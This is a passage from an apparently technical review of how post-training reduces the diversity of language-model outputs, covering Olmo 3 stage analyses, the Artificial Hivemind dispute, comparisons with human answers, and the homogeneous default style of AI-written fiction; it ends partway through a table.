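MARA did not visibly reduce quality, but the variety it added was mostly in wording. Every kind of training reduced the variety of meaning, and MARA did not restore it. The number of distinct answers rose clearly only in the last row, and even that result is uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.25. Ordinary training had hardly reduced that number, so MARA had little to restore.

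MARA also carries a risk that this experiment may have been too small to reveal. MARA raises the reward of answers that score well but are unlikely under the reference model, and reward models tend to be least reliable on those answers. The bonus could also encourage length, because longer answers are less likely as a whole.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. The probability of each outcome then becomes proportional to its reward, so if two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy produces the first two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time. This preserves variety, but the policy still gives the worse answer a third of the time, which is a poor result when the user wants only the best one.

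Changing the type of penalty is a less certain remedy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that alternatives to the usual KL divergence could preserve variety when models are trained on verifiable rewards. But Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another measure from the same family does not remove the bias they identified. GX-Chen and colleagues also find that measuring KL in the other direction can still produce a single dominant answer. These alternatives may slow the loss of variety without making the policy match people's preferences.

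In Dierking and colleagues' method, the developer must choose how often each view should appear when a prompt calls for several. An AI judge identifies the view each answer expresses, and training maximises the reward while keeping the mix of views close to this target. In their experiments, this improved the reward on one cultural value and moved the mix of views on another closer to its target.

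Human answers can provide a baseline for how varied a model's answers should be. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the rate among people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. On three large surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 before fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on enough human responses, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, where the team compared the structure of solutions, the ratios before fine-tuning ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than those of human programmers.

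This remedy needs many people's answers to similar questions. Surveys provide these, but they are expensive to collect from physicians or lawyers. Skobelev and colleagues note that more preference comparisons would not have the same effect, because they would not remove typicality bias or change the shape of the RLHF objective.

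## Tracing the loss of diversity through the training of Olmo 3

Long before researchers knew which part of training was responsible, they noticed that tuned models repeat themselves. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), one of the first detailed accounts, blamed the wrong method. In it, the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the company Conjecture, compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, with the base model davinci. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, often giving each successive word a probability above 99%. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci's choices were fairly even. When janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer, text-davinci-002 often returned to the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text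 became nonsense before it became usefully varied.

The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus then learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, changed the title and apologised for spreading the mistake. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different method, which turned out to be supervised fine-tuning on highly rated examples. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

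The correction does not clear human feedback, because picking examples by their ratings also selects what people approve of. If annotators approve a share a(y) of the copies of answer y, a model that perfectly imitates the approved samples ends up with

π ∝ π_ref · a(y)

Selection by approval raises the probability of an answer with 60% approval, relative to one with 40% approval, by a factor of 1.5, as does RLHF with β = 1. One round of such selection seems too mild to produce 99% confidence in a stock phrase, unless annotators rejected nearly everything else. Janus also still thought RLHF could cause mode collapse. One example was an over-optimised OpenAI summariser that used the same template, including its spelling mistakes, for almost every post.

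### The first controlled comparison

Separating the stages requires training the same model in several ways and sampling from each version, as Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. The reward models learned from human comparisons, about 64,000 of them for the summaries. They then drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts.

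RLHF made a model's answers to the same prompt much more alike than supervised fine-tuning did. It also made answers to different prompts slightly more alike, whatever their subject. But models trained with RLHF did better on unfamiliar material, for example when summarising news articles after learning to summarise Reddit posts.

The result is narrower than is often assumed. Skobelev and colleagues point out that Kirk's team found the loss of variety in summarisation but no meaningful difference in instruction following. One possible reason is that the supervised model for instruction following was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The supervised model's answers may therefore have lacked variety before its own preference training began. Kirk's team also took the fine-tuned model as their starting point, so their comparison can't show how much variety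 fine-tuning had already removed.

Later studies traced the loss of variety to different training stages for different tasks. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety: how uncertain a model is about the next word, and how much its finished answers differ.

### Measuring variety in meaning and in wording

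*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to locate the loss. It examines Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model from every stage. The study covers 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks that range from school mathematics to short stories. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of about 7,500 prompts.

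Their main measure is semantic distance. A separate language model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and

semantic distance = 1 − average cosine over all pairs

The second measure, the Vendi score, expresses variety as an effective number of different answers. It takes the 16 × 16 table of cosines, divides it by 16 and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which add up to 1. Then

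Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Sixteen identical answers give a single eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1. Two unrelated answers, each appearing eight times, give two eigenvalues of ½ and a score of 2. Sixteen unrelated answers give a score of 16.

On story prompts, the finished reasoning version of Olmo 3 had a semantic distance of 0.20 and a Vendi score of 2.6. These values look much more like 16 variations on one theme than two or three distinct stories, because a Vendi score is not a count of groups. If all 16 stories were equally far apart, at 0.20, the score would be 2.7. Fourteen identical stories and two unrelated ones would have a larger distance, 0.24, but a score of only 1.6. The two measures use the same vectors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

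Counting phrases can make it look as though post-training increased diversity. A third measure counts the different sequences of one to five words across the 16 answers and corrects for length. For the reasoning model's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Both can happen at once because different words can express the same idea, as in "Time is a river that carries everything away" and "the years sweep us along like a stream". Base models probably also score badly because they tend to repeat themselves within a long text, which lowers the number of distinct phrases even when the 16 stories are unrelated.

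### Where each version of Olmo 3 lost its variety

Three lines of models start from the same base model. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

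The table gives the average change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think model's loss of variety occurred before it was trained on preference comparisons. Little was then left for DPO to remove, and reinforcement learning restored a little. In the Instruct line, DPO removed much more, over a third of the remaining variety.

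The table shows −38 for Instruct because it measures everything against the base model, but the Instruct line starts from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning. That model had kept 38% of the base model's variety. The developers fine-tuned it again on the broader data, which increased variety by 24 points, to 62%.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model loses diversity, and they advise developers to draw on more than two teachers. The recovery in the Instruct line supports them. But the two datasets differ in much more than the number of teachers, since one contains reasoning traces and the other contains examples of calling software functions. Nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data, so the idea that more teachers help remains a sensible guess.

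The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the figures for the Instruct line on six of them.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Predicting what a program does (CRUXEval) | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −49 | −9 | −4 |
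| Contested questions (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Requests from chatbot users (WildBench) | −61 | −2 | −1 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of diversity on stories, contested questions and ordinary requests, and DPO adds little. On summaries and program prediction, DPO accounts for most of the loss and supervised fine-tuning for little.

The team also tested whether reasoning before answering made Think's answers so similar. They made the Think models answer at once by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18 points on school mathematics and by 32 on geometry, but on most tasks the answers were about as similar as before. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and not in the format. Their results for summaries fit this conclusion less well. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's semantic distance on Reddit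 posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. An AI judge preferred these summaries to the reference ones only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so bad summaries may account for much of the recovered variety.

### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Some loss of variety is an improvement. If a base model gives eight correct answers to a sum and eight different wrong ones, a better model will give sixteen similar answers, and nobody will miss the errors. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic distance twice on the tasks that a program can mark, once over all the answers and once over the correct ones. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

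(fall in distance among correct answers) / (fall in distance among all answers)

They put this share at 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing without commas, and between 57% and 64% on the mathematics tasks. Their figures for the programming tests were lower, at 38% on MBPP, a set of short problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval.

These percentages are approximate. In the same study's published averages, the distance on IFEval falls by 0.153 over all of Think's answers (from 0.349 to 0.196) and by 0.146 over the correct ones (from 0.333 to 0.187). Dividing the second drop by the first gives 95%. The same calculation gives 65% for MBPP, which would make real narrowing the larger part of the loss there. The published percentages may average over models or prompts differently. Both calculations put the tasks in the same order and give about 10% for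 HumanEval.

Weak models are also hard to compare because the distance among correct answers can be measured only for prompts with at least two correct answers. The base model solved few HumanEval problems, so its correct programs come mostly from easy ones, which may have only one obvious solution. The comparison therefore probably understates how varied its correct programs could be.

Variety among correct answers is useful because a developer can sample a model many times and take the most common answer. On school mathematics, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%. Think had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% of problems on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were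 twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 points for the Think model without its reasoning.

Voting depends on correct answers agreeing and wrong answers varying. It usually made the models less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### What verifiable rewards do

RL-Zero's 93% is partly explained by the training having changed these models less, so the figure alone does not show that automatic rewards are harmless to variety. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first try, about the same as the base model, and an AI judge rated their stories level with the base model's. One variant, trained for longer on code, is a partial exception. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first try, up from 1.6%, and its overall semantic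 distance did not fall, but its correct programs were more alike than the base model's.

Karouzos and colleagues partly credit the lack of a KL penalty, which they suggest let the models rediscover suppressed answers. The study did not test this explanation, because it included no model trained with the same reinforcement learning plus a penalty. The kind of reward also seems to matter. The variant rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while the first code variant kept 88%.

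Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give a less favourable picture. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through a set of problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

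Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training from the fifth pass to the twentieth barely improved the model's first attempts and made it worse at finding rare solutions. Average Pass@1 on two difficult tests went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They argue that most of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, p is about 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem cannot raise Pass@256, but it still makes the model favour whichever solution it already produces most. This argument is slightly overstated, since one success in eight attempts can also come from a much smaller p. A problem with p = 0.01 produces at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its Pass@256 is 92%, so some room for improvement remains.

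The experiments still mostly support the explanation. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Even with ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number. A falling Pass@256 is therefore poor evidence for the claim, made by some earlier researchers, that reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing new.

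The two studies are compatible because they measure different parts of the distribution. Suppose training cuts the probability of an unusual correct solution from 1% to 0.1%, and the model has no other way to solve the problem. Pass@256 then falls from 92% to 23%. But the unusual solution appeared in only about 2% of pairs of answers before training, so the average semantic distance hardly changes. A model could therefore keep 93% of its semantic distance and still lose many of its rarest correct solutions.

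### How much of this concerns human feedback

The Olmo 3 study provides little direct evidence about human feedback. Think's roughly 200,000 preference pairs came from Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. Instruct's 260,000 pairs included some judged by GPT models. The 23 points that Instruct lost during DPO therefore resulted from training on preferences that came largely from machines. People may have influenced those preferences indirectly, through the models' own training, but the study cannot measure that.

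Kirk's experiment is better evidence about human comparisons, and it also found a large loss of diversity in summaries. The similar results with human and machine preferences suggest a cause common to both kinds of training, such as the way the training objective amplifies small differences in reward. It is equally possible that AI judges have learned people's liking for familiar text. Training two copies of the same fine-tuned model on the same pairs, one with human labels and the other with AI labels, would help to separate these explanations.

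The Olmo 3 figures are also limited to one family of models at one size, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's average semantic distance was 0.37 at its recommended temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.32 at 0.6. That difference is too small to explain the losses, but the team did not repeat the check on the trained models. Semantic distance also cannot show which views have disappeared. A model could give sixteen differently argued answers to a political question and take the same side in all of them.

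### Whether base models already converge

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the loss even earlier, arguing that models learn the answers they later repeat during pretraining and that post-training only brings them out. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same question was already above 0.7 for most questions. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The set of questions with the most uniform answers also changed little from stage to stage.

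To find out what fine-tuning contributes, the team trained the base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors demonstrated the form "[topic] is a [something]" but did not include the five test topics. The trained model still had clear favourites for most of the test topics, such as a river for time, although no example had mentioned them.

The team then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the new example used the image that the model already produced most often, 48% to 92% of its metaphors on that topic used it. When the example used the model's sixth most common image, 1% to 12% did. An implausible image had no effect. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its metaphors.

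Prompting alone could produce the same favourites. When asked only to complete "time is", the base models gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", the Llama model chose a river 87% of the time, while the Olmo model chose a thief 85% of the time and the Qwen model did so 76% of the time.

This is good evidence that a base model can already have strong preferences, but it does not show that they came from ordinary human writing. The web pages in recent pretraining data include many chatbot conversations. A base model given a cheerful assistant's opening may continue in the style of those chatbots, some of which had been trained with RLHF. Fortier and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge, but they did not examine any pretraining data.

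Their claim that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is also too strong for their own results. The model learned the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times. Commercial developers fine-tune on millions of examples, where a metaphor that a teacher model overuses could easily recur that often.

### Which claims conflict

Differences in the tasks tested explain most of the apparent conflict between Fortier's finding that DPO adds little and the 23 points that the Instruct line lost at that stage. Fortier and colleagues asked only open-ended questions. On the similar tasks in Karouzos's figures (stories, contested questions and two sets of general requests), Instruct lost an average of about 9 points to DPO, after supervised fine-tuning had already left it about 56 points below the base model. The large losses from DPO came in summaries, program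 prediction and some of the mathematics, which Fortier's team did not test.

A base model can also favour certain answers under some prompts and still lose much of its variety during fine-tuning. The base version of Olmo 3 produced varied answers under Karouzos's prompts and uniform ones under Fortier's assistant-style prompt. Fine-tuning may make the uniform behaviour permanent, in which case both studies describe the same change.

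They do disagree about the remedy. Karouzos and colleagues recommend more varied fine-tuning data, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because their model didn't learn from examples that didn't match its existing tendencies. Skobelev's experiments support the first view, since fine-tuning on enough human answers also corrected models that had started out more varied than people.

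Skobelev and colleagues prove why this has to happen if the imitation is good enough. Let p be the distribution of human answers to a question and q the model's. The chance that two independent answers match can differ between them by at most

√KL(p ‖ q)

The proof treats two independent answers as one draw. The difference in match rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between the human pairs and the model's pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. The divergence for a pair is twice that for a single answer, so the match rates differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. If that divergence is 0.01 nats, for example, the match rates are at most 10 percentage points apart. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so with enough data it should bring the model's variety close to that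 of whoever wrote the examples.

The theorem applies to any teacher, so a model that closely imitates two language models will be about as varied as the two combined. This is consistent with what happened to Think. In the one-sided training by Dierking and colleagues, the favoured view also became dominant early in the first pass through the data.

Fortier's model probably resisted because it had too little data. Its training set contained a single metaphor for each topic, whereas Skobelev's models needed roughly 3,000 survey answers before their typical match rates settled within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer answers could even reduce variety. One model started close to the human level, but early in training it gave matching answers more than twice as often as people did. The surveys were multiple-choice, though, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. No one in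 these studies has tried the same remedy on stories, where two good answers almost never match word for word.

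## Do different models give the same answers?

A user who dislikes one chatbot's ideas and asks another expects the models to differ, as does a developer who fine-tunes on answers from several teacher models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' answers differ. They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended queries that people had typed to GPT-4, and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each query 50 times.

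Answers from the same model were very alike. For each model and query, the team averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers, and this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models also used the same phrases. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family gave identical mottos for a self-help page.

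### What a similarity of 0.8 means

As in the Olmo 3 study, the cosine compares vectors that represent the answers' meanings. One answer to "Write a metaphor about time" might compare time to a river that carries us along, and another to a thief who steals our hours. The ideas differ, but the answers share a subject, language and form, and are probably about the same length. These similarities bring their vectors closer together.

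The only baseline Jiang and colleagues gave was that answers to different queries had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that. They obtained the original answers of 43 of the models and looked for pairs that answered the same query with different ideas. When Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by idea, such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. When a clustering program sorted them, the median was 0.72 and 32% exceeded 0.8.

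A rough calculation helps in reading the original figures. Suppose that two answers with different ideas have an average similarity of 0.7, and two with the same idea have 0.9 (a guess). If two answers share an idea with probability m, then

average similarity = 0.7 + 0.2m

An average similarity of 0.8 means that half the pairs share an idea. For different models, the averages range from 0.71 to 0.82, which corresponds to between 5% and 60% of pairs sharing an idea. These percentages are only illustrative because the true values vary from query to query, but they show that a small difference in similarity can correspond to a large difference in how often models repeat one another.

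Schaeffer and colleagues agree that some of the effect remains under their stricter test. Pairs of answers to the same query exceeded a similarity of 0.8 in the original study two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did in Schaeffer's. However, the stricter test compares models with an imaginary group in which nobody repeats an idea. People asked for a metaphor about time would repeat the river metaphor too, so the result doesn't show that models are less varied than people. The test could also be too strict, because the answers with different ideas all came from models, and a shared writing style may have raised their similarity.

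In another of the original measurements, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,250 answers to each query from 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this count would be 1 if the models were completely distinct and about 22 if they were interchangeable. Here too, nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people.

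### One river, not two clusters

The best-known figure in *Artificial Hivemind* plots 1,250 metaphors about time, with each answer's long vector reduced to two dimensions. Jiang and colleagues described the points as forming two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. The two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among the answers, and clustering programs found anywhere from 4 to 52 clusters, depending on the topic and method. That spread is a good reason not to trust any particular number of clusters. It is more informative to count the images themselves. Claude Fable 5 read the 750 metaphors about time and recorded what each answer compared time to:

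| Image | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 answers that gave just one, 85.1% used the river. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers from 43 models, and weaving appeared in 3.3%.

The critics are therefore right that the second cluster barely existed. But a single image that appears in 80% to 90% of answers is, if anything, more uniform than two clusters would be. Their stronger criticism is that time was a favourable example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Fable 5 could classify, which is still a lot for a task with no right answer.

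### Prompting as a remedy

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that the solution had to come from training, after trying min-p sampling. This method discards words that are much less likely than the most likely one, which allows a high temperature, but 61.2% of pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is little evidence about other remedies. Some of Schaeffer's group had earlier reanalysed the human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no sign that min-p increased variety.

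They tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. The most effective one told the model, "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." One vector-based measure of the spread of the pooled answers rose from 13.8 to 44.8. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Fable 5 could classify.

The evidence that the answers contained more ideas is weaker. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, a change that chance could easily explain. The share of answers that Fable 5 could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes the count harder to trust. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the new metaphors. The prompts also increased the variety within each model's answers more than the differences between models, which did not increase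 at all on one of the three measures.

Different models may agree on what counts as unusual. For *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when the prompt said "a fruit", but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Prompts like these, and Verbalized Sampling, can help one user get a less obvious answer, but they will do less for variety across a whole population if everyone uses the same prompt.

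The current version of *Artificial Hivemind*, from October 2026, makes weaker claims on all three disputed points. The caption of the time figure now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still refers to two primary visual clusters. In a new note, the paper describes the similarity of answers to different queries as "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". It also now calls sampling methods an important part of the solution, alongside training. It still reports the measured similarities and still calls the effect "pronounced", a claim that depends on a comparison with people that the study did not make.

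### How people compare

That comparison would not be very expensive. Fifty people and 50 models could each answer the same 100 queries once, with the same length limits. The people would have to write under supervision, without chatbots. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small set of crowdsourced answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Other people would then group the answers by idea, without knowing which came from models. This would show how often two people share an idea, compared with how often two models do. At three minutes per answer, the writing would take 250 hours, well under half the time that physicians spent on ClinAlign.

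No study seems to meet all these conditions yet, but Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, come close. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a project whose volunteers had written at least three answers to each prompt. Twenty-three open-weight models then answered the same prompts 50 times each. With the same embedding model that Jiang's team had used, the average similarities were:

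| Answers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two from the same model | 0.857 |
| Two from different models | 0.750 |
| Two from different people | 0.657 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because each compares different authors. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages (the exception was Basque, which many of the models write poorly). Switching between models also seems to help, closing about half the gap in variety between a single model and people.

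The human figure of 0.657 is lower than the 0.70 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. This fits their suspicion that a shared style makes models' answers look alike even when the ideas differ, though the two studies used different prompts. If they are right, style explains part of the gap between models and people.

The main weakness is that the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, and longer answers have more room for the same standard points. Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters and found that the gap between a single model and people hardly changed. But they did not repeat the comparison between different models, which matters most here, with the shortened answers. The opening of a long answer is also not the same as a short answer. With only about three people per prompt, the study can't show which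 ideas people would have shared.

Comparing one-word answers avoids the problems of length, style and embeddings. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each, and counted matching answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when told only to pick a word. Their second choices also agreed, with mustard making up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

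For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with people from an earlier psychology study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. Orange was the first fruit that came to mind for 14% of people, but the models named it in only 3 of their 828 answers. People were more uniform when asked for a country, with 66% naming the United States, where they lived.

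Parikh points out that this was not a matched experiment. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and they listed as many examples as they could, but only the first counted. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, so the choice of people is unlikely to explain the gap. The result is strong evidence that models agree with each other more than people do on the first example of a category, but weaker evidence about essays or career advice, where an answer contains many choices.

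*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using standard creativity tests. Models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers controlled for response structure. These studies make it likely that models as a group give less varied responses than people do, but the size of the difference for ordinary open-ended requests remains uncertain.

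### Reward models where annotators disagree

Preference training could make models agree if reward models favour one of several equally good answers. To study this, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 750 answers and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs, making 31,250 judgements in all. They then checked how well the scores of six leading reward models matched the average human judgement. The match was worse for answers of similar quality and for answers on which the annotators disagreed most. The same was true of AI judges.

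A single score fitted to ratings hides disagreement, just as one fitted to comparisons does. Suppose all 25 annotators give one joke a 3. For another joke, 12 give a 5, 12 give a 1 and one gives a 3. Both jokes average 3, so a reward model that predicts the average perfectly scores them the same, even though the second would delight about half the users and annoy the rest. To account for this disagreement, the developer would need a model that predicts the spread of ratings, or a separate score for each kind of user.

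A real reward model also makes errors, and will probably score one joke slightly higher than others that are just as good. With a weak KL penalty, training can then make the language model tell that joke almost every time. If different developers' reward models made the same error, their language models would tell the same joke.

The reported drop in accuracy is partly a matter of arithmetic, however. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z. Its correlation with quality is

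√(Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)))

If Var(X) and the noise variance are both 1, the correlation is 0.71. Among answers of similar quality, Var(X) might be only a quarter as large, which lowers the correlation to 0.45 even though the noise hasn't changed. Disputed answers have a similar problem. The most disputed ones tend to have similar average ratings, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 must average 3. Those averages are also less precise, and the smallest group of disputed answers, the top 2% of 750, contains only 15.

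A fairer standard would be how well half of the annotators predict the average of the other half on the same answers. If people also do much worse on these answers, the reward models have no special difficulty with disagreement. Training on those unreliable scores would still be a practical problem.

### Why the models might agree

Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor the critique establishes a cause. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes, and leave tests of base models to future work. Schaeffer and colleagues examined only the measurements and the remedy. Both teams sampled models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their results can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of anything else the models have in common.

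Some evidence suggests that shared training text matters. When Fortier and colleagues gave three base models from different developers the opening of an assistant's reply, all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Parikh took the handful of answers that the 105 models gave most often in each category. Base models already ranked the most popular of these first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

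Word frequency alone does not explain these favourites. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the vegetables that the 105 models named, and potato less than 1%. How often texts use a word as an example of a vegetable may matter more, but Parikh did not measure this.

Later training then makes the favourites more dominant. Parikh measured how often open models gave the most popular answer after each stage:

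| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, though some of it only reflects the model learning to answer at all. DPO added a few points in the Olmo models and subtracted some in Tülu.

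Models may also copy favourite words from one another, as the largest Olmo model may have done with "serendipity". The base model never picked the word in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time, and DPO and reinforcement learning then reduced this to 2%. The word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those showed a simulated tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh did not retrain the model without these examples, so their connection to the model's choice is only a plausible guess.

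Even models that seem unusual often have the same first choice as the rest. WizardLM-2, popular for its varied writing, gave some of the least conventional answers of the 105 models at the normal temperature. When Parikh set the temperature to 0, so that it always gave its most likely answer, it became the most conventional of all. However, further training of a base model can change its first choice. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base model had different first choices in 40 of the 96 categories.

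A researcher could isolate the effect of human preferences by fine-tuning two unrelated base models, each on answers written by a different group of people, and then training each with RLHF on comparisons from its own group of annotators. If the two models' answers became more alike during RLHF, neither shared fine-tuning data nor copying from other models could explain the change.

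## Fiction: how writers and other readers judge the default style

Different chatbots often write very similar stories when a user asks for a story without giving a topic. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) analysed 20,000 such stories from four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. A lighthouse featured in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and "Elara", appeared in 88.3%. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in recent English novels.

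Critics of AI fiction complain about its voice as well as its recurring lighthouses. The novelist Vauhini Vara wrote in *WIRED* in 2023 that ChatGPT's voice is "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Researchers have since found ways to quantify most of these complaints, and the results don't support all of them.

### What the default style consists of

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 published short stories and used a model to infer a writing prompt from each. Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from the same prompts. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. An AI judge answered 304 questions about each story, and its answers agreed well with people's on a small sample (a kappa of 0.84).

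| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
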